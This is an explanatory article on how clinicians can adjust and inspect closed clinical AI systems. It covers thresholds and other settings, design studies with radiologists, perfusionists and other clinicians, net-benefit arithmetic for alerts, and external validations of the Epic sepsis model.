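# Control interfaces for clinical AI: how clinicians can adjust a closed system and inspect its intermediate steps

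## What a control interface is, and what stays hidden behind it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from patient data to do a medical task, such as finding a nodule on a scan or outlining a tumour before treatment. Hospitals usually buy it as a finished product. Its maker trains a model, in effect a very large formula whose numbers come from the training data, and keeps it private. Clinicians see the input, the output and whatever the maker has chosen to show or leave adjustable in between.

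The control interface is the part of the system through which users change what it does and see how it reached a result. Anything in it that changes the system's behaviour is a lever, such as a slider, a correction or a stop button. A display that only shows how a result came about is a view. Products range from those with many levers and views to those with almost none.

### One case, from scan to treatment

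Avenda Health makes planning software for doctors who need to know how far a prostate tumour extends before they treat it. According to a description on the site of Innolitics, a company that republishes US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device records, the software takes in magnetic resonance (MR) images, biopsy and pathology results, and clinical data. It is meant only for patients in whom a pathologist has confirmed a lesion of at least Grade Group 2 on the Gleason scale, which grades how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope, and only after someone has uploaded the biopsy coordinates. The first way people control the software is therefore by deciding which patients and data it gets.

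Some products give the user finer control over the input. With RevealAI-Lung, which scores lung nodules, the radiologist picks the nodule (Innolitics, 2026). Innolitics' *qCT LN Quant* describes a program in which the user places two seed points and the software uses them to outline and measure the nodule.

Then the system prepares the data. The prostate software has to align the images with the biopsy coordinates and, because its map covers only the prostate, identify the prostate's boundary. A mistake here affects every later step. A view of the prepared data would let a user catch the mistake early.

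The next stage produces intermediate outputs, which are results the system generates between the input and the final result. The main one here is a cancer map, which gives every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of containing significant cancer. The doctor can see the whole map. Other makers show much less. One lung program in the records at Innolitics outlines the lungs, searches for candidate nodules, classifies them and then filters out false alarms caused by bony protrusions or the colon. The radiologist sees only the remaining marks, so if the filter removes a real nodule, the program doesn't show that it was ever a candidate.

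In the prostate software, the map gives each voxel a score, and the user selects the threshold that turns the map into a boundary. Lowering the threshold includes more tissue, some of it healthy, while raising it risks leaving cancer outside the boundary. The software also attaches a confidence score to the boundary, which gives the user some feedback on the choice.

A threshold of 0.3 has a clear meaning only if the score is calibrated, so that about 30 per cent of the voxels scoring 0.3 contain cancer. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) points out that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action if the predicted risks are too high or too low. RevealAI-Lung's score also runs from 0 to 1, but it is a relative score, not a percentage risk of cancer. The software shows a histogram of reference cases beside the score to help users interpret it.

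The boundary becomes a recommendation when someone proposes treating the area inside it, and an action when someone treats it. Doctors can still redraw the boundary or ignore it. Triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading list, can also have a control at this last stage. According to Innolitics, users of Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage can turn off notifications of a collapsed lung or of fluid around the lungs. This setting determines whether anyone is notified of the finding and does not change the model.

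### Weights and settings

Engineers use the word "parameter" for both weights and settings. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training determines. There are often millions of them, and a single one rarely has a medical meaning. Settings are values the user may choose, such as a threshold.

A program that reads chest X-rays for bone-health services shows the difference between moving a threshold and changing a model's weights. Innolitics gives results for the same model at two thresholds. At 0.3849, it caught 89.3 per cent of patients who had the condition and correctly ruled it out in 89.0 per cent of those who did not. At 0.4834, the figures were 85.3 and 90.9 per cent. The higher threshold therefore means 40 more missed cases per thousand patients with the condition and 19 fewer false alarms per thousand without it. New weights might improve both figures at once, but moving the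 threshold can only improve one by worsening the other.

A few research systems let users see and change the model's weights. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows users how much each word counts towards "work" or "personal" and lets them raise or lower its weight. This is feasible because each weight belongs to a readable word. RevealAI-Lung, by contrast, extracts thousands of machine-vision features from the region around a single nodule, so a radiologist with full access to its weights would not know which one to adjust.

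### Why makers keep the model closed

Makers commonly withhold the weights, code and training data, largely for commercial reasons. For *The black box and the physician*, Desmoulin (2024) interviewed French cancer professionals. One radiologist found a mammography program "very, very opaque" and attributed this partly to industrial property. The same radiologist thought a rival program a little more open because its maker had explained that a figure of 63 per cent meant that 63 per cent of such images in its database were cancer. This explained the output, but the algorithm remained closed. Dekker defends the commercial interest, arguing that developers with firmer control of their intellectual property are more likely to innovate, and that broad duties to explain weaken that control.

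Security is another reason to keep the weights hidden. An attacker who has them can calculate small changes to an image that flip the result. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) notes that even explanations may help an outsider infer whether a given record was in the training data.

Regulation is another reason not to let hospitals alter a model's weights. The test results behind an approval apply to one version of a product, and nobody could say whether they still held after such a change. Desmoulin suggests that the European Union's AI Act may even lead developers to prefer tools that stop learning before they come into use.

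Publishing a model's weights would remove corporate concealment, but that is only one source of opacity. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also lists users' lack of technical knowledge and a mismatch between human reasoning and very high-dimensional mathematics. Even an expert who had the weights could not tell by inspecting them why a particular input led to a particular output.

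Hospitals do have outside access, meaning they can give the system inputs and settings and see what it returns. A hospital can run its own past patients through the system and compare the results with what happened to them, look at the results for men and women separately, or change one laboratory value and see how the score changes. Some explanation methods also need only inputs and outputs. They vary the input many times and fit a simple model to the responses. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result, typically draw on the model's internal calculations, so the hospital depends on the maker for them. Outside tests cover only the cases that someone thinks to try, which limits what they can prove.

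### Understanding a result, changing it, answering for it

A doctor looking at the prostate boundary may want to know why it runs where it does, to move it, or to defend the treatment that follows. These aims tend to be confused with one another. *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study with physicians, argues that an explainable system would let users evaluate outputs, detect errors and thus exercise control. But someone who has detected an error still needs a way to correct it, or at least the authority to disregard the result.

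Suppose three people work with the same boundary. A planner moves a slider to adjust the threshold until the region looks right, then passes the plan on. She has changed the result without knowing why any voxel scored as it did, and she does not decide on the treatment. A month later, a research fellow reviews the case with a display, which we assume is accurate, of what drove the score at each point. He understands the result but cannot change it and is not responsible for it. The urologist receives the finished plan without a slider or an explanation, treats the patient, and is responsible for the treatment.

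The urologist's position is common. The FDA's 2025 papers on BriefCase-Triage, which flags suspect scans, make the clinicians it notifies responsible for viewing the full images, whether or not they have any say in what the algorithm flags. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, find that black-box output conflicts with the idea that the physician bears ultimate responsibility. In their review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) discuss the opposing argument that we hold physicians responsible when they use MR scanners, even though they could not fully explain how the scanners work. The comparison has some force, but a radiologist can often see that an MR image is bad, while a bad cancer map may look exactly like a good one.

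Changing a system's settings without understanding them has its own dangers. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, recall the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco in 2013, in which the pilots relied on the auto-throttle to hold their speed and failed to realise that they had misconfigured it. They had used the control without understanding what the setting was doing, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

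### Is an opaque system acceptable?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that when a more accurate model is available, a blanket preference for a simpler one puts patients at risk, and that without some offsetting benefit it is "simply a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes London's reasoning as an appeal to consistency: AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

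Critics reply that a model, unlike a drug, may behave quite differently in the next hospital. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images ungradable. They answer that this objection concerns the algorithm and its training data. A clinician can compare a patient with the training population without any explanation of the output, and a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong result. The comparison works for recorded differences, such as age. It works less well for lighting, though it is far from clear that an explanation would have helped there either.

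Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make a different argument against prioritising accuracy. An accurate output helps a patient only through what doctors do with it, and they may ignore or misread a system they cannot interpret. In some settings the less accurate model could therefore do more good, and the preference for accuracy would be the lethal prejudice. Cinà and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose between accuracy and explanation. They want rigorous validation by default, with explanations added to guard against loss of control, because models can rely on spurious correlations and become less reliable when the data change. They concede that a clinician can judge whether an explanation based on a patient's glucose makes sense, but that a highlighted patch of an image does not show what the model recognised in it. That limitation matters for the prostate map.

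Most of today's explanations are post hoc, meaning that a second method approximates, after the fact, what the model did. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, report that such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. They still defend the methods, citing an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the model's output alone. They also cite studies in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend in the debate over explanations.

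A third, less developed position is that adjustable behaviour can serve some of the purposes of explanation. A doctor who changes an input and sees the score change learns what the system responds to, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring count the ability to predict such changes as a degree of causal understanding. Controls can also help when users no longer understand what the system is doing. Ong and colleagues cite the pilots' rule for that situation, which is to reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they know what is going on again.

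There is little direct evidence that controlling a model helps people understand it. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compared people who steered a model by hand with people who had automated steering. The two groups' gains in understanding did not differ significantly (p = .68), although the gain was significant within the manual group (p = .019) and not within the automated group (p = .093). Trust did not differ either. What users learn probably depends a lot on what they can adjust. A urologist who moves the prostate threshold learns where the cut-off lies but not why a voxel scored 0.4.

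### Bedside, department, maker

So far "the user" has meant several people. The clinician at the bedside works on one patient at a time and can pick the nodule, move the boundary or overrule the result. The department configures the system for everyone. *It depends* (2024), which drew on design sessions with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya, lists four things to adapt to each clinic: what the AI does, which medical problems it covers, where its threshold is set and how it explains itself. The maker fixes the weights and decides which controls exist and who gets them. In Optellum's lung-nodule software, for instance, radiologists and pulmonologists can see the malignancy score but nurse practitioners cannot, according to Innolitics' *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic*.

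The AI Act gives rights to information to the "deployer", the person or body that uses a system under its own authority. Desmoulin observes that this does not directly cover people who work under someone else's authority, though doctors may be covered because of their professional independence. People also need different information depending on their role. A maker's engineer can use an account of the network's layers, but the professionals Desmoulin interviewed, all of them involved in developing such tools, cared more about the training data and the validation.

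A clinician, a department and a product's maker can disagree about a single threshold. The clinician may want to lower it for a patient they are worried about, but the department may have fixed it to keep the number of alerts manageable, and the maker may have tested the product at only two values.

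## Deciding what clinicians should be able to adjust

Designers can prevent some of these disagreements by finding out, before a product exists, who needs to change what and how often. The usual method is human-centred design, in which a team builds a system around the people who will use it and tests it with them repeatedly. The international standard ISO 9241-210 (ISO, 2019) sets out the requirements. *ISO Requirements for Human-Centred Design* (Wolters, 2015) reduces them to four activities: working out who will use the system, for which tasks and in what surroundings; specifying what those people need; producing a design; and testing it with users and modifying it. Specifying needs largely determines which controls a control interface includes, and Wolters warns that it takes more than asking users.

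### What each method can find

Watching clinicians use their current equipment shows who uses which parts of it and what interrupts them. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use devices, suggests asking clinicians during or after the work why they acted as they did. But observation can't show how they would use a control that doesn't exist yet, and a few days on a ward will probably not include a rare emergency. The guidance acknowledges that infrequent but hazardous situations are hard to identify.

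Interviews can cover rare events, but people are poor at describing needs they have never had to think about. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians said from the start that they wanted to know where a model's training data came from, but they saw how much the mix of patients mattered only after looking at a sample reporting form. One then said that if all the patients in the data had the same stage of lymph-node spread, the model might not suit someone at the next stage. Participants can also influence one another. Jung (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, studied a screen that recommends ventilator settings and met nurses and physicians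 separately, partly so that the physicians would not sway the nurses.

Paper sketches and clickable mock-ups expose bad wording before anyone has written much code. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, showed a mock-up to perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. It had one button to reject the AI's advice and another to request a "different action". The perfusionists found the pair confusing, so the team renamed the second button "alternative action". Mock-ups cannot show how people react to repeated false alarms over the course of a day.

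A working prototype can help show what clinicians need to adjust, within the limits of its data. In *It depends*, a study of radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, a model correctly marked three findings on an X-ray, including a collapsed lung. One radiologist pointed out that the image might still not be urgent, because a patient already under treatment could have had the same three findings a week earlier, in a worse state. The prototype had no patient histories, so no setting could have filtered out findings that the doctors already knew about.

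In a think-aloud test, people say what they are thinking as they work, which reveals misreadings that a completed task would hide. In *From Insights to Interface* (Arun, Dahlem and colleagues, 2025), ophthalmologists who tried an eye-scan prototype asked where on the scan the software had measured the fluid and what exactly a blue box was marking. Because talking also changes how people work, the FDA allows the technique during development but not in the final validation test.

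The FDA expects that final test to use the finished design under realistic conditions, cover every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Observers record errors instead of relying on participants' opinions. Time counts only where speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. Measuring performance can correct an overly favourable impression of a system. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), 87 participants made the right referral 59.9 per cent of the time with AI and 50.8 per cent without it, with no increase in workload, but the AI alone did better than the participants using it. A designer cannot tell from such an average which part of the screen to change.

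None of the prototype studies in this section had at least 15 people in each user group, so they can find problems but not estimate how common those problems are.

### Thirteen radiologists, seven sites

*It depends* reports on 19 sessions with 13 radiologists, nine senior and four junior, whose workplaces ranged from Kenyan sites with a single radiologist to a Danish hospital with more than a hundred. Sessions lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The first seven, all in Kenya, used mock-ups. In the other 12, radiologists tried a working model on real, anonymised chest X-rays, reading images with and without its help and adjusting it to suit their practice. The researchers identified ten dependencies in the transcripts, meaning ways the right configuration varies with circumstances.

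| What to configure | What the right choice depends on |
|---|---|
| What the AI does, such as sorting the queue or marking findings | Type of clinic; user's expertise |
| Which findings it looks for | Type of clinic; user's expertise; patient's situation |
| Where the threshold lies | How medicine defines the finding; user's expertise; patient's situation; user's workload and time with the system |
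| How it explains a result | What the finding looks like on the image |

The type of clinic made the clearest difference to what radiologists wanted from the AI. A radiologist at a busy specialised hospital in Kenya wanted it to sort the queue, so that a critical X-ray would not be left until hundredth in line. With only five waiting, the same radiologist saw little point in sorting. At a Danish imaging clinic, the worry was that a small tumour would be missed and nobody would look again until the patient came back weeks or years later. A radiologist there wanted software that would check the finished report for omissions, which the prototype could not do.

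Sites could also differ over the threshold. A senior radiologist at a large private hospital in Kenya expected its managers, worried about lawsuits, to insist on a setting that caught everything, and thought some colleagues would find this irritating. The radiologist thought public hospitals, where patients rarely sue, would choose differently. The choice of findings varies too, because a trauma centre sees many more collapsed lungs than a hospital where most patients have coughs and fevers.

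Clinicians can interpret the same control label differently. Danish and Kenyan radiologists, for example, use "consolidation", a word for a kind of shadowing in the lung, in different ways, so a slider with that label would not mean the same thing to both groups.

People voiced these preferences after about an hour with a prototype, and no site ran its chosen settings for a month to see whether staff still liked them. After buying the system, a hospital can switch off findings but cannot add new ones, because whoever labels the training data decides which findings the model can detect.

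### Agreement and disagreement in other specialties

Eight perfusionists took part in the heart-surgery study. Six gave interviews, four commented on the mock-up and five tried the final version. Experts on the team had written the system's advice by hand, using records of past operations, rather than generating it with AI. The five testers completed 84 per cent of 15 set tasks without help. Like the radiologists, the perfusionists said that practice varies between hospitals and with experience, and they were interested in adjustable thresholds and alerts. Above all, they wanted to be free to ignore the advice. One predicted resistance to anything that demanded a response and suggested a timeout instead.

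Perfusionists and intensive-care physicians disagreed about decision trees, which present a recommendation as a series of yes-or-no checks. The perfusionists preferred them to a table of probabilities and to a description of what would have to change for another action to be right. Jung showed mock-ups with invented data to four physicians and four nurses at a German hospital. All four physicians judged a rule-based explanation, drawn as a tree or written as an if-then rule, unsuitable for clinical work. Most of them found it clear and attractive, but they objected that it would give "false security" because simple rules could only approximate the model.

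The two results can be reconciled. The perfusionists were judging trees that experts had drawn to fit hand-written advice, so there was no underlying model for the trees to misrepresent. The physicians had worked on the ventilation project and knew that a complex model would underlie the rules. They questioned whether the explanation would be faithful, meaning that it would reflect what the system had used to reach its result, which a preference test on a mock-up cannot show.

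The ventilation study also found that physicians and nurses on the same ward wanted different things. Physicians wanted the full list of inputs, with values and times, and wanted to judge for themselves whether a value was out of date. Nurses wanted the shortest version. They also asked for a way to correct a wrong input value by hand, which the physicians had not requested.

Arun and colleagues tested their eye-scan prototype, again with simulated AI output, on five ophthalmologists. It scored 82.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use. Hunsicker and Sonntag obtained 81.75 with 11 ophthalmologists and a different system. Scores like these mean that people found the screens easy to use, but they don't measure whether anyone would notice a wrong suggestion. The comments are more useful to a designer. Trainees liked the overlays as a way to learn,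 while senior doctors tended to leave the AI's suggestions alone unless they added something new. One participant wanted to be able to give a one-line reason for rejecting a suggestion.

### Who should hold which lever

As a starting rule, each control should go to the people who can see what it does and who live with the consequences. The style of an explanation affects only the person reading the image, so that person should choose it, rather than the department choosing for everyone. One Danish radiologist found that a heat map suited a collapsed lung, which covers a large area, but blurred a fracture, for which a box worked better. Individual clinicians should also be able to dismiss a suggestion, and to correct an input provided that the system records who made the correction, since colleagues will rely on the new value.

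Who should set thresholds is harder to decide. The Kenyan radiologist who expected managers to demand a catch-all setting did not want administrators to control the threshold, reasoning that radiologists in one department differ in ability and should choose for themselves. Individual choice works if the AI only marks findings on one person's screen. If it sorts a shared queue, one radiologist's change rearranges everyone else's work, so the department should decide. Trainees are another exception. Both junior and senior radiologists thought that juniors should see only high-certainty predictions, because doubtful ones would confuse them and make more work for their supervisors. A department could reasonably fix the threshold for trainees and let senior staff adjust theirs within a range.

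The maker should set the outer limits on how a tool can be used. Mingels recalls a breast-cancer tool called INFLUENCE, built to estimate the risk of recurrence after curative treatment. When researchers used it to recommend a first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews thought it safest for the software to block such uses. The clinicians were divided, and one objected that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. A warning may be enough for a fit patient just over an age limit, because a doctor can judge whether that patient resembles the people in the training data. But clinical judgement cannot turn a recurrence estimate into a comparison of first treatments, so blocking that use has little downside. Several clinicians also expected colleagues to tire of pop-up warnings and stop reading them.

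Safety limits matter more when a device acts without a clinician approving each step. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation on their own, but did not test a system. Nine clinicians saw little value in technical details of the algorithm, and only three brought up formal explanation tools unprompted. Seven stressed clear safety boundaries, for instance to prevent a harmful change while the patient is driving. Several wanted hard limits, which ordinary software outside the model enforces regardless of the model's output. The clinician would then control the device by choosing its permitted range in advance. The maker could set the widest safe range and let the clinician narrow it for each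 patient.

### Defaults, ranges, previews and undo

Many people never open a settings panel. The ventilation nurses said they would stay on the first screen, and Jung concluded that designers should not put necessary information only on the second. The default for each setting likewise has to be acceptable for someone who never changes it. The obvious choice is a value that the maker has tested and the department has checked on its own patients.

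The last radiology prototype offered two ready-made levels, high and medium confidence, and separate sliders for individual findings. This is a good arrangement because most users can pick a level and ignore the sliders. The sliders should cover only the range the maker has tested. Typed values need the same limits, since it is easy to misplace a decimal point. Three of the five ophthalmologists preferred stepping a number up and down to typing it.

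Radiologists in both countries had trouble imagining what a change of threshold would do. The final prototype added an estimate of the number of false positives, but junior and senior radiologists still found it hard to relate to practice. One called the choice "a bit arbitrary". Another wanted to try settings out and see how many cases the AI missed or over-called. The hospital could come close to this with a preview, rerunning last month's X-rays at the proposed setting and showing the radiologist which marks would appear or vanish. This requires only outside access, though someone would have to check the changes against the final reports to know whether they were improvements. Mingels's (2026) reanalysis of the Dutch interviews supports the idea indirectly, since clinicians build expertise by experimenting with AI systems and it is better that they do so on old cases.

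The case for undo and reset rests more on reasoning than on these studies. Undo restores the previous value, and reset restores the department's default. Users need both because few people remember where they began after four or five adjustments. Neither can reverse a treatment already given or deliver a missed alert on time.

Clinicians also need to see which settings are active. The FDA counts a better understanding of a device's status among the benefits of human factors work. The perfusionists most often had trouble filtering the feed of events and switching between the modes for surgery and later review. In both cases, what the screen shows depends on a filter or mode that a busy person can lose track of. Thresholds carry the same risk. One Kenyan radiologist thought of lowering the threshold on Fridays so that no critical X-ray would wait through a thinly staffed weekend. On Monday,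 a colleague would need to see that the lower threshold was still active, or the change would have to expire automatically.

When the ventilation system found no problems with its inputs, the physicians wanted the screen to display "No Input Warning" and the nurses wanted that space left blank. The physicians' version is safer, because the space can also be blank when the check has failed to run.

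### The price of another lever

Critics of adjustable systems can argue that every control takes attention and lets care vary from one user to the next. The perfusionists considered fatigue from hours of scanning monitors and answering alarms the main cause of surgical errors, and extra sliders would give them more to watch. In its guidance, the FDA prefers designing a hazard out to warning people about it, and its examples include removing features that users might select by mistake and automating steps they tend to get wrong. Care would also vary if two radiologists in a department used different thresholds, because whether the software marked a patient's nodule would depend on who was on duty.

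Testing also becomes harder, because three possible levels for each of six findings give 729 configurations. A maker can test each finding separately, but the number of marks a radiologist has to check in a day depends on all six settings together.

A fixed setting also has drawbacks. Senior radiologists complained that software marked findings they considered obvious, and that checking these marks took time. If they could switch off such marks once, they would no longer have to check them every day. A fixed threshold doesn't make care uniform either, because a quiet clinic may tolerate a number of false alarms that could lead a busy one to ignore the system. Some variation is also desirable. Senior radiologists in both countries would accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung, which may need a chest tube at once, than for findings where a miss matters less.

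This reply works well for levers that a department sets a few times a year, with a record of each change, but it is much weaker for levers that someone has to handle in the middle of a case. None of these prototype studies compared errors with and without a given lever, so they cannot show when adding another becomes harmful. Until someone makes that comparison, anyone proposing a bedside lever should have to justify it. During an operation, a perfusionist needs a way to dismiss advice, but can adjust the alert thresholds before the patient arrives.

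## Setting the threshold for an alert

A threshold is the simplest setting in a control interface, and in many alert systems it is the only one a hospital can change. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so a hospital has to know how many of each to expect and how much each one matters.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

An alert for a patient with the disease is a true positive (TP), and an alert for a patient without it is a false positive (FP). Silence is a false negative (FN) if the patient has the disease and a true negative (TN) if not. Three measures follow from these counts:

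- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the disease who set off an alert.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the disease who don't.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients and 2 per cent of them, or 200, have the disease. Setting A has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It finds 160 patients with the disease and raises 980 false alarms, so staff get 1,140 alerts, of which 14 per cent are right. Setting B uses a higher threshold, with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. It finds 120 patients with the disease and raises 294 false alarms, so staff get 414 alerts, of which 29 per cent are right. Moving from B to A finds 40 more patients but raises 686 more false alarms, about 17 for each extra patient found.

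Whether 17 is too many depends on what staff do when an alert arrives. If a nurse takes another blood pressure reading, it may be a bargain. If a doctor starts a toxic drug, it probably isn't. Net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues introduced in 2006 according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, brings this judgement into the arithmetic:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

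Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk of disease at which someone would act. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that someone who would act at 10 per cent accepts nine false positives for each true positive. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example in which p is 5 per cent, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. Statisticians call p the "threshold probability", which can be confused with the alert threshold. The first reflects a judgement about harms, while the second is a value on the model's own scale, which may not be a probability.

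For someone who would act at a 2 per cent risk, each false alarm subtracts 1/49 of a case from the number found. Per 10,000 patients, A then has a net benefit of 160 − 20 = 140 cases and B has 120 − 6 = 114, so A is better. For someone who would act only at 10 per cent, each false alarm subtracts 1/9 of a case. The net benefit is then about 51 cases for A and 87 for B, so B is better. The two settings are equal at a risk of about 5.5 per cent, which corresponds to the 17-to-one ratio above.

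Net benefit is above zero exactly when the share of alerts that are right is higher than p. A clinician who would act at a 10 per cent risk therefore gains from an alert that is right 14 per cent of the time, but would be better off without one that is right 4 per cent of the time.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures and lists net benefit, plotted over a range of p, among the few that are essential to report. Many evaluations instead choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (Youden's index). This rule implies a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, because it gives the same answer as net benefit for someone who would act at a risk equal to the disease's prevalence. In a population where 2 per cent are ill, that person would accept 49 false alarms per case detected, regardless of what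 action the alert leads to.

Net benefit does not account for limits on staff time, because it gives the fiftieth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first. Departments also have to consider alert burden, the number of alerts staff must handle. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that ran a model for 15 months with an alert at a predicted risk of 5 per cent. The model caught 76.4 per cent of cases, with a median of 9.6 false alarms a day. A cut-off of 3.6 per cent would have caught 80.1 per cent, with 12 false alarms a day. Triage nurses working without the model caught 54.3 per cent and raised 6.4 false alarms a day. A head of department can use figures like these to decide whether staff have time to check two or three more patients a day.

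### The same threshold with different patients

Now suppose the hospital extends its screening to a healthier group, in which only 0.5 per cent have the disease. The threshold, sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Setting | Prevalence | Alerts per 10,000 patients | Right alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,140 | 160 | 14% |
| B | 2% | 414 | 120 | 29% |
| A | 0.5% | 1,035 | 40 | 4% |
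| B | 0.5% | about 330 | 30 | 9% |

Under setting A the number of alerts hardly changes, so a manager who watches only the volume will not notice that 96 in 100 are now false. The best setting has changed even though nobody's opinion about the harms is different. Someone who would act at a 10 per cent risk should now switch the alert off rather than use either setting. Someone who would act at a 2 per cent risk used to prefer A and should now prefer B, by about 24 cases to 20.

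The number of alerts at a fixed threshold can also drift while prevalence stays the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracked fixed thresholds for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis over several years at two hospitals. At one hospital, alerts and false alarms gradually increased for all three conditions while the number of cases stayed about the same, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient, which gave the models more data that could trigger an alert. There was no such rise in alerts at the other hospital.

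### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. The software includes a proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model came out in 2018. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on their own past patients, using a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, meaning that a random patient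 with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It said each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. This is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but raising the threshold can only make the model miss more patients, and at 6 it was already missing two in three. The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. One of the researchers accepted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise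 to be clinically meaningful.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two emergency departments in Houston that ran the same version at the same threshold throughout 2023. The model raised alerts in only 5 per cent of 145,885 visits. It caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, and 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. In half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for nurses and physicians, much as Epic had, though no threshold would have helped much with the late alerts.

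When COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients, the same threshold produced more alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, again at a threshold of 6. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The number of alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. They had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, so some of the increase may have been warranted.

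### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can have the model's weights adjusted to their own patients, which few makers allow. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the old version. The pooled evidence also mostly concerns the old version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

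The largest test of the new version covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold each system would need to catch 60 per cent of cases, so that the sites could be compared.

| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | Share of alerts right |
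|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

A hospital therefore can't expect another hospital's threshold to perform the same way on its own patients. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. The table also shows that MetroHealth had the best specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Emory or in Oregon, because sepsis was less prevalent among its patients.

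The 60 per cent figure somewhat overstates sensitivity. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that gap. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity to about 42 per cent.

Still, the new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. At the same sensitivity, 13 to 26 per cent of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's, an improvement that moving the threshold could not have achieved.

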